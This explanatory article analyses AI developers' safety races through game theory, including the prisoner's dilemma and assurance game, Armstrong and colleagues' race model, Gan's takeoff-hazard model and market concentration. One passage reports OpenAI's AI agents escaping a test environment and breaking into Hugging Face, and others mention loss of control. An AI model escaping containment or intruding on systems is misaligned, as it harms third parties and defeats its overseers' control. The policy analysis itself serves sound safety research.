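# Strategic Interaction Among AI Developers and the Regulation of AI Risk

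## What changes when a regulator faces several developers?

Strategic interaction among AI developers is the way that companies and state projects working at or near the most capable level of AI influence one another's choices about speed and safety. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Their systems could greatly speed up progress in medicine and science. They could also help attackers break into computer networks or make biological weapons, and many researchers fear that people could lose control of the systems. AI fits poorly with the textbook theory of regulation, which starts from one firm whose activity harms other people, because several developers work at the same time and watch one another.

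In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of the leading companies could in theory have slowed its own work at any time. But the industry's proposals depended on other companies joining in and, to some extent, on government rules. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why a developer might want a slowdown but not begin one.

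### From one developer to two

Suppose a company is about to release an AI model and can skip a month of safety tests. Skipping them earns it an extra $10 million in sales but makes an accident more likely, which adds $30 million in expected damage (the damage multiplied by the added probability of an accident). The company would bear $4 million of that and everyone else $26 million. The company skips the tests because its $10 million gain exceeds its $4 million share of the damage, although the world as a whole is $20 million worse off in expectation.

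Economists call the $26 million an externality, a cost that falls on people other than whoever causes it. The standard remedy is to charge the company for it. A charge of $26 million makes the company face the full cost, though in this example any charge above $6 million would change its decision. The regulator can work this out from information about one company and the harm it might do, without considering anyone else's conduct.

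When the company has a rival, the $10 million is no longer fixed, because it depends on whether the rival also takes the month for testing. If the rival does, the company loses few customers by delaying, because they have nowhere better to go. If the rival skips its tests, the company might lose its market. A charge that is large enough in the first case may be too small in the second. A rule on one company also changes the other's calculation, since the rival now knows that its competitor will be a month late. The rival may feel less pressure to hurry, or it may try to take advantage of the delay.

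In game theory, the *players* are whoever makes the choices, here two developers. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, not only money. A *best response* is the choice that gives a player its highest payoff, given what the others do. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't predict which one the friends will reach.

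### Two games with numbers

Two developers each choose between being careful and cutting safety to go faster. The table gives their payoffs in two different games.

| What the developers do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 each | 4 each |
| One cuts safety, the other is careful | 4 for the one that cuts, 1 for the careful one | 3 for the one that cuts, 1 for the careful one |
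| Both cut safety | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer with a careful rival gets 4 by cutting and 3 by being careful. With a rival that cuts, it gets 2 by cutting and 1 by being careful. Cutting is better by 1 in both cases, so the developer doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Both developers therefore cut and get 2 each, although each would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful.

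Promises don't help here, because a developer that fully believed its rival's promise would still do better by breaking its own. A penalty above 1 makes care the best response to either choice by the rival. With a fine of 1.5, for example, a developer gets 2.5 from cutting alone and 0.5 if both cut, so both take care, get 3 each and pay no fine. The fine has to apply to both developers. If the regulator fines only one, that developer takes care and gets 1, while its rival keeps cutting and gets 4.

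The assurance game swaps the 3 and the 4. It is also called the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each developer now does best by matching the other, so the game has two equilibria, one in which both take care and one in which both cut safety. If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, its average payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from care and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from cutting safety. The two are equal when *p* is one half, and care has the higher payoff when *p* is above that. A developer that prefers joint care to every other outcome can therefore still cut safety, simply because it puts the chance of a careful rival at 40%.

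A regulator needs penalties in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the assurance game it may only need to give each developer confidence that the other will be careful, for instance through inspections whose results both can see. Even a rule that binds only one developer can be enough in the assurance game, because the other has its own reason to be careful once it believes the rule will hold.

A fine above 1 would also work in the assurance game, and a fine of 0.5 would lower the confidence a developer needs from one half to one quarter. A government that can detect cutting and fine both developers therefore doesn't have to know which game they are in. Knowing the game becomes important where nobody can levy the fine, as between the United States and China.

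### The dispute over which game fits AI

Journalists and advocates of racing tend to describe competition among AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signatories said competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone. The article called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat.

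That description fits both games in the table. In each, a developer that is careful while its rival cuts gets 1, and both developers prefer joint care to joint haste. The executives' calls for a joint slowdown don't settle which game applies, since a player in either could sincerely make them. The games differ in whether a developer that was *certain* of its rival's care would still want to cut.

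The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, from August 2026, argues that a developer with enough fear of disaster would not build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) if its rival held off. In its model, two sides each choose whether to build, and both get zero if neither does. Let *W* be the value of winning with a controllable system, *D* the loss from a disaster, and *q* the chance that the winner loses control. Building while the other side holds off is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is positive only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*).

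The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and an assurance game above it. The threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Even above the threshold, each side prefers to build if it expects the other to build, because in the model the rival's decision has already created the danger of disaster, and joining in gives it an even chance of winning. The essay therefore treats verification and assurance as the hard part of any agreement.

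The essay quotes two opponents whose arguments could support the prisoner's dilemma view. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety camp, points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas on the safety camp's own view, building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. The loser could not retaliate, so only a probability of disaster "well north of 50%" would deter anyone. This argument about payoffs holds only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be unstable because "breakout" would be too easy and a lag of months could become permanent. But that is largely a worry about confidence, which would also apply in an assurance game.

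The essay's formulas show how much this worry matters. The threshold for *q* doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to the rival, but how confident a side must be that the rival will hold off does. With *W* at 10, *D* at 90 and a 20% chance of disaster, the two sides are well inside the assurance game. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold off once it thinks there is about a 44% chance that the other will. If losing is five times as bad, that figure rises to about 71%.

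A better defence of the prisoner's dilemma rests on what decision-makers perceive. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes conditions under which universal acceleration is the only equilibrium, although everyone would prefer joint restraint. It adds that actors may see the loss of sovereignty or market position as certain and immediate, and a disaster as only possible and far off. People who think this way act as if *D* were small. *D* may also be small for companies. In the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, and they note that restraint would be easier to support if firms also counted the losses to society. One reader of the August essay objected that *W* could be enormous for an individual leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing.

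Several academic authors agree with the essay, at least about states. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous, which makes the situation a "trust dilemma". Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast clearly serves even the racers' own interests.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) revise the payoffs that advocates of racing assume for two states deciding whether to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in every cognitive field. The advocates' payoffs are as follows: 3 each if neither state races, 4 for the racer and 0 for the other if one races alone, and 2 each if both race. The paper first lowers the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers. Racing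 remains dominant, since 4 is still more than 3 and 1 is still more than 0. It then lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring lasting domination, and concludes that racing is no longer dominant. This is strictly correct, but only because racing and holding off now pay the same when the rival doesn't race. Racing still pays more when the rival races, so any chance of that makes racing the better choice. The paper's case therefore depends heavily on its further claim that a state makes its rival less likely to race by holding off.

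Which game developers face may also depend on the decision. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI safety, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. A company might gain from training a larger model when a rival has stopped, but not from being the only one with poor security. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a single model that can produce either game, depending on whether the first-mover advantage outweighs the shared risk.

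Over a short enough period, there may be no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn only 1 each, so in any single round both do better if both are unsafe. But the risk of disaster builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect a total of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Over the whole race, both therefore do better if both stay safe, provided the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

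The essay is right that developers aren't necessarily in a prisoner's dilemma just because slowing down alone would put a developer at a disadvantage. Its claim that real developers are past the threshold is less convincing. Amodei and Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. A 10% chance is just enough to reach the threshold if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, but nobody has measured that ratio for any developer.

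### How developers' preferences differ

The ratio can differ between developers. Some fear a disaster more than others, because they think it more likely or would mind it more. Some also put a higher value on winning. A developer may also care a great deal about who wins if it does not. For example, an American company might accept second place behind another American company but dread second place behind a Chinese one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expresses all of these concerns. He warns of losing control of AI systems, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and worries that not building AI would place it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

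Patience also affects how much risk a company will accept. Suppose two companies each earn 1 a year. One values each year's profit at 90% of the year before, so its future profits are worth 10 to it. The other values each year's profit at half the year before, so its future profits are worth 2. Both can gain 1 today by accepting a 20% chance of a disaster that ends all profits. The patient company declines because its expected loss is 2, while the impatient one accepts because its expected loss is only 0.4. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater patience and a higher risk of disaster likewise both favour restraint.

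Some developers are also ahead of others. Roussel and colleagues find that a leader who fears disaster may pause while a state that is behind keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake.

These differences can make a careful developer look reckless. Suppose developer A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and developer B those of the assurance game. A cuts safety whatever B does. B knows this and cuts as well, since it gets 2 by cutting and only 1 by being careful. A fine above 1 on A alone makes A careful, and B then becomes careful without a fine, so A gets 3 and B gets 4. But a regulator that sees only their conduct can't tell which developer needs the fine, because both are cutting safety. If it fines B by mistake, B becomes careful and gets 1, while A keeps cutting and gets 4.

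## Why does a developer that fears disaster still race?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused part of its work on new models. In early September it released GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote within days that no developer could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki thought none had made enough progress on monitoring AI systems or on alignment, which means making them pursue the goals their developers intend.

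The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game give each developer only two choices, so they can't show how much safety a worried developer gives up, or how much of that loss comes from wanting to win. Two models with finer choices can show both, though the second relies on many assumed numbers.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains what Roussel and colleagues consider the first formal model of a race to the bottom on AI safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, because the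 winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Here *e* is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster; at an enmity of 1, it is just as bad.

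Suppose there are two teams, *µ* is 1 and enmity is 1. Neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one of them lowers its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.008. But it also adds a percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team cuts its safety, and its rival does so for the same reason. Both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain from another cut of the same size has shrunk to 0.005 and no longer exceeds the loss.

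At that point the chance of disaster is 50%. Because the teams' safety cuts cancel out, each team still wins half the time, as it would if both were perfectly safe. But the risk of disaster has lowered each team's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25.

When nobody knows any team's capability, which Armstrong and colleagues find to be the safest case, *n* teams stop cutting safety at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or stay at full safety if that number is above 1. Halving the enmity *e* in the example to 0.5 brings both teams back to full safety. Halving *µ* instead lowers safety to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster to 75%. A low *µ* means that the teams' capabilities are close together, so a small cut in safety greatly improves a team's odds of winning. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards technical approaches in which taking risks gains a team little, and reducing enmity by building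 trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

Fear of disaster enters this model through enmity, *e*, which is how much a team prefers winning to losing divided by how much it prefers winning to a disaster. If winning is worth 10, losing 0 and a disaster −90, then *e* is 10/100, or 0.1. Two teams with that much fear choose full safety whenever *µ* is at least 0.2. But if *µ* is 0.1, they still accept a 50% chance of disaster. Fear makes cutting safety less attractive, but a team still has a reason to do it, because carelessness helps the team win and can cause a disaster only if it does win.

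Enmity also depends on how the winner and the losers divide the prize. Bova and colleagues extend the model so that every firm promises to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose firms promise half, and they consider donating the winnings 20% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, an enmity of 1 then works like an enmity of 0.56. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 10%, because the firms have less to lose by coming second, even though they want the AI as much as before.

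Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out time. In it, a team that goes slowly is safer because it takes precautions, and it learns nothing from the extra months. Some team also always builds the AI, so the model can't be used to work out how long developers would wait if they could all wait together. These omissions matter for the slowdown that developers now discuss. Amodei, for example, argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment research.

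### How haste adds danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a model around the value of that extra time. The model has three identical developers in a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer has its own compute (chips, data centres and electricity) and always uses 5% of it for safety research. It chooses a share for capabilities research, keeps that share fixed throughout the period, and uses the rest to serve customers.

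If a developer devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and AI itself speeds up the research, so most of the progress comes late. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Halving the research share to 25% extends the period only to about 22 months, because a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

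The danger at any moment has two sources. Gan calls them state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Both shrink as safety knowledge grows. If *F* is the level of capability, the hazard is

(*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* and *k* set the size of the two sources and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been.

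A hazard that adds up to *H* over time gives a disaster probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), so Gan's full-speed total of 1.39 means a 75% chance of disaster. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last 3 months, when the most capable models arrive in quick succession.

When developers wait, they know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but they are also exposed for longer to the risk from their current models. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard if all the developers delay by one more month. At full speed, the extra knowledge removes 10.8% of a unit of cumulative hazard and the extra exposure adds 2.6%, for a net reduction of about 8.3%. This lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to about 73%.

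All of this benefit comes from safety research. If developers learned nothing from the research, a month of delay would only add exposure, and *V* would be negative. Developers would then have no reason to slow down, even if they could all do so together.

### When a month of delay is worth it

Each of the three developers in Gan's model has a business that keeps its value as long as there is no disaster. They also compete for commercial leadership, a prize worth three times as much as one of these businesses, so the prize makes up half of what the industry stands to gain. A disaster caused by any one developer destroys the businesses and the prize for all of them.

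Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee victory. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

If all three developers are at full speed and one decides to take a month longer, it would receive everything a month later, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.25% at a discount rate of 3% a year. Its chance of the prize would also fall by about 1.7 percentage points. Because the prize is large, that lowers its expected payoff by another 2.5%. The delay would reduce the industry's hazard, but only by a third of *V*, because its two rivals would stay at full speed. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if a third of *V* is at least 2.75%, which means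 that *V* must be at least 8.25%.

The general condition for developers to stop speeding up is

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the strength of the contest (how much a month's lead improves the odds), and *π* the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the first term is 0.75% and the second 7.5%, which sum to Gan's 8.3% after rounding. Gan splits the first term into 0.25% from discounting and 0.50% from the hazard externality, which arises because a developer ignores the benefit of its delay to its two rivals, who gain as much from the delay as it does.

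If a common rule makes all three developers wait, none loses ground to the others. Amodei makes the same point in proposing a coordinated slowdown "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The hazard also falls by all of *V* instead of a third of it. The developers would then accept another month of waiting whenever it saves more than 0.25%, the loss from discounting alone.

The best rule for the developers cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute. It lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and lowers the disaster probability from 75% to 6%. Even that small share would become a large amount of compute, because by month 69 each developer's compute would have grown about 2,900-fold, and 0.06% of it would be more than everything the developer had at the start. The result therefore assumes that chip production keeps doubling for nearly six years while developers hold back.

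Gan's common rule produces this slowdown even though it maximises only the developers' combined payoff and leaves out everyone else's losses. By the model's formula, each developer's expected payoff is more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race.

Yet each developer would break away if it could. If one goes back to 50% while the other two stay at 0.06%, it arrives 51 months ahead of them and has about a 96% chance of winning the prize. The chance of disaster rises from 6% to about 40%, but the developer's expected payoff still goes up by about 40%. Gan's developers are therefore in something like a prisoner's dilemma.

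Part of that temptation comes from the way Gan simplifies the game. Each developer picks one research share for the whole period, so the two slow developers can't respond when they see a rival getting ahead. The game also leaves out income from customers during the takeoff period. That income would give developers a reason to do less research, since they would have more compute to sell, but also a reason to do more, since better models would bring in income.

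### Is the contest the main cause?

The contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8.25 percentage points in the racing condition, but that share also depends on the hazard externality. Better odds of winning the prize are worth only 2.5% a month to a developer. The hazard externality triples this to 7.5% because the developer counts only a third of the benefit of delay.

Gan tests the two forces by removing each from the model. Without the contest, a lottery awards the prize regardless of who arrives first. Without the hazard externality, each developer takes into account all the hazard its own research adds, as it would under an ideal charge for that hazard.

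| What drives the developers | Lowest *V* at which they accept a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

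Going from the race to the common rule lowers the disaster probability from 75% to 6%, a drop of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it from 75% to 12%, so the contest accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. Removing the externality first lowers it from 75% to 33%, and the contest then accounts only for the remaining drop to 6%, about 39% of the total. Gan also reports the average of the two shares, 65%.

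The contest and the externality multiply each other's effects, so the share of the risk attributed to each depends on which is removed first, and neither order is more correct. A more useful question for a regulator is how far the risk would fall if it could remove only one. In Gan's main case, removing only the contest leaves a 12% risk, while removing only the externality leaves 33%, so the contest is the better target. Weakening the contest also helps. If each month of lead improved a developer's odds by half as much, the developers would spend 8% of compute on research and the disaster probability would be 49%.

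The ranking reverses when Gan lowers the chance of disaster at full speed to 25%. The developers then accept a month's delay only if it saves at least 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the disaster probability to about 4%. The contest explains 69% of the gap if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second and 44% on average. Removing the externality alone now slows the developers more than removing the contest alone. They would spend 3.1% of compute on research without the externality and 5.2% without the contest.

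### Where the numbers come from

Gan chose the strength of the contest, *κ*, to fit an assumption instead of measuring it. The paper assumes that racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research and calculates that a month of delay is worth 8.3% at that speed. Discounting and the externality explain 0.75% of this, and Gan sets *κ* so that the contest explains the rest. Anything else that makes real developers hurry, such as impatient investors or a belief that the danger is small, would therefore be counted as part of the contest. The method also can't separate the strength of the contest from the size of the prize, *π*, because the research share determines only their product.

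The assumed share of 50% is at least plausible. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for customers, so research made up about 60%. Epoch AI calls these figures somewhat speculative, and they don't separate safety research from capability research. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, research made up about 79% and 95% of compute spending in parts of the same year. Gan's main result barely depends on this input. With an assumed share of 25% or 75%, the contest still explains 90% to 92% of the gap if it is removed first.

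How much a developer loses in a disaster matters much more. In Gan's model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's, a company loses only its own future. If each developer also cared about the harm to everyone else, and gave it nine times the weight of its own loss, it would value a reduction in hazard ten times as highly. With the contest unchanged, it would accept a month's delay that cut the hazard by only about 0.8%. That threshold is close to the one at which developers stop when there is no contest, where the disaster probability is 12%.

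For developers that fearful to spend half their compute on capability research, the contest would have to be about eleven times as strong as in Gan's main case. A one-month lead would have to more than double a developer's odds of winning the prize. If that seems too strong, then developers that spend this much on capability research either give the public's losses less weight or think a disaster is less than 75% likely.

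The 75% is an illustration. Gan takes it, along with the 18 months and the three companies, from a passage in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals for regulating AI companies. The AI Futures Project says there that it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and it offers the numbers only "for the sake of example".

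Gan uses a fourth number from that passage to estimate how much a month of delay reduces the risk. The AI Futures Project supposes that the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government set a limit on it. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would achieve the same reduction, and works out from this how fast safety research must produce knowledge. But the AI Futures Project expects its scheme to create delay and also give companies reasons to withdraw misaligned models, choose safer designs and pay for better monitoring. If those measures produce part of the improvement, Gan overstates how much a month of delay reduces the risk.

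Overstating how much a pause lowers the risk would affect the race as well as the benefit of stopping it. If a year's pause lowered the risk only to 50%, spending 50% of compute on capability research would not be an equilibrium, however strong the contest. With the contest at Gan's original strength, developers would put the maximum 95% of their compute into capability research. Something similar happens if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Each month near the end is then so dangerous that hurrying through it greatly reduces exposure, and waiting is worth less. Lengthening the takeoff period to 36 months barely changes the main results.

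The contest may not be needed to explain the race if developers think the danger is low enough. If the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push developers past 50% research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. The comparison is imperfect because the model's figure is conditional on takeoff at full speed, and Gan argues that it should therefore be higher than a general forecast. But a developer that believed the risk was 10% would pass 50% research even with no prize to win, and a regulator that removed the prize would not slow it down.

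## Are fewer developers safer?

Governments usually welcome more competitors, because competition lowers prices and improves products. Among AI developers, it may also reduce safety, because companies that take time for testing risk losing customers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. A government could try to weaken this pressure by allowing mergers or keeping new companies out.

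### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to reach AGI first. Each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a disaster. A disaster would harm the losers of the race as well as the winner.

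A simplified example, with numbers that don't come from the paper, shows why the number of firms matters. Suppose each firm's payoff is 100 if it wins with a safe AGI, 0 if a rival wins with a safe AGI, and −100 if there is a disaster. All firms have equal resources, and a firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of disaster equals the fraction of its resources it spent on speed.

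In equilibrium, each firm spends 20% of its resources on speed when there are two firms and 27% when there are four. If the industry has 100 units of resources in both cases, going from two firms to four raises total spending on speed from 20 units to 27. The chance of disaster rises from 20% to 27%.

The reason is that a firm with more rivals gains more from extra speed. When one of two firms spends 1% more on speed, the industry total grows by 0.5%, so the firm's share of the total grows by about 0.5%. When one of four firms does the same, the total grows by 0.25% and the firm's share by about 0.75%. The extra spending makes the firm's AGI more dangerous by the same amount in both cases. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same result in their own model, where dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of disaster when AGI arrives.

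### Racing when AGI isn't worth having

With two firms in the example, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's AGI is safe 80% of the time. The chance of winning with a safe AGI is worth 40 to each firm. The 20% chance of disaster reduces this by 20, leaving an expected payoff of 20. With three firms the expected payoff is zero, and with four it is about −9, so all four would be better off if nobody built AGI.

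Yet none of the four firms gains by quitting. A firm that quits can no longer win, and the other three keep racing, with at least a 25% chance of causing a disaster. Quitting is therefore worth −25 or less, compared with −9 for staying. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues define the critical market size as the number of firms at which the expected payoff turns negative. When every firm gets more resources, AGI arrives sooner whatever the industry's size, but the risk of disaster falls if the industry is below the critical size and rises if it is above.

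The example produces the same pattern if firms also care about when AGI arrives. When resources are very scarce, each firm spends about 25% of them on speed, however many firms there are. As resources grow, this share falls towards 20% with two firms, stays at 25% with three and rises towards 27% with four. With two firms, each expects to gain from AGI, so impatience gives it an extra reason to hurry. With four, each expects to lose from AGI, so it has some reason to delay it. Both reasons weaken as resources grow, because AGI will then arrive soon whatever any one firm does.

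A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. But it is hard to know whether an industry is above or below the critical size. In the example, the critical size is three firms if a disaster is as bad for a firm as winning is good, twelve if a disaster is a tenth as bad, and barely more than two if it is nine times as bad.

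The paper also finds a case for adding a developer if it is public and cautious. In the example, a fifth private firm would raise the chance of disaster from 27% to 29%. A public developer with the same resources, spending only 10% of them on speed, would lower it to 26% because it would sometimes win. The four private firms would be about as reckless as before. According to UChicago Harris, the paper's public project would also encourage private competitors to be more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude only that mergers, resource rules and cautious public entry can improve welfare in some environments.

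### When each developer brings its own compute

A new AI company often brings new investors and data centres instead of taking a share of its rivals'. Gan models this case by having every developer keep its own compute as others join. The results for two, three and four developers follow, where *V* is again the hazard that a month of delay removes.

| Developers | Lowest *V* at which they accept a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Disaster probability |
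|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Each added developer strengthens both forces behind the race. A developer's caution now benefits one more rival, but the developer ignores that benefit. It also has one more rival from which it can take the prize. With four developers, research reaches the highest level the model allows.

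These figures depend on how Gan measures danger. In the main version of the model, the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same however many developers there are, so each newcomer makes every other developer less dangerous. That is hard to believe when each company trains its own models, any of which might escape control.

Gan also considers a case in which each developer adds a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the three-developer total. Each developer then bears the same share of the danger from its own research, however many rivals it has. By Gan's formula, the lowest *V* at which developers accept a delay is 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four. In this case, a fourth developer makes the others slightly more willing to delay, because a month's head start adds less to a developer's chance of winning the prize when there are more contenders.

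The total risk still rises, from roughly 55% with two developers to just over 80% with four, but most of the increase now comes from having more places where a disaster could start. If this version is closer to the truth, a merger does little for safety unless it closes one of the two companies' research programmes.

Gan also treats developers as identical, though real ones differ. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 27% with three developers and 47% with six. This argument for fewer developers would hold even if competition didn't affect anyone's behavior. It assumes, however, that whoever limits the number can't tell in advance which developers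 are reckless. A regulator that could tell would do better to exclude the reckless ones.

### Open publication as an alternative

Gan finds a way to stop the race without changing the number of developers. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same body of knowledge. One developer's discovery then advances all of them, so no developer can get ahead, and the prize gives none of them a reason to hurry.

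Publication also removes the hazard externality. With three developers, each developer's research makes up a third of the common effort. If one does slightly less, everyone arrives later and the shared hazard falls, both in proportion to its share. The developer therefore weighs the full benefit of a month's delay against the full loss from waiting, which is the same trade-off used to set a common rule. Average research falls to the level it would have under that rule.

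Gan gives three ways real releases fall short of this ideal. First, a developer that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start, which in Gan's model multiplies its odds of winning the prize by almost 1.6. Second, developers keep some research private, which also rewards speed. Third, foreign rivals can read what domestic developers publish, an effect the model leaves out.

Gan's result also covers only disasters caused by losing control of AI, not deliberate misuse. Publishing every advance would help people who want to break into computer networks or make weapons, and a slower race might not make up for that. Developers would also have a reason to cheat, because one that secretly kept a major discovery would regain its head start while still learning from everyone else.

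### The costs of concentration

Having few developers has disadvantages even if it makes a disaster less likely. The most familiar is higher prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, in which several providers of AI models compete without restraint. They cut prices until they gain nothing from serving customers, and then they leave the market. Customers benefit from the low prices while they last, but companies with no profits have little to spend on safety and little to lose in a disaster. Some market power might therefore make developers more careful, though customers would pay more. Slower progress is another disadvantage for customers. A lawsuit described in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) claims that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

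Concentration also affects politics. Colville (2026) warns in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that a monopoly or oligopoly in AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, would give a few private corporations extraordinary power. These companies might use it to weaken safety rules. A regulator that oversees only one developer also cannot compare it with rivals, and a government that relies on that developer may hesitate to shut it down. The models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not include politics, so they omit these dangers.

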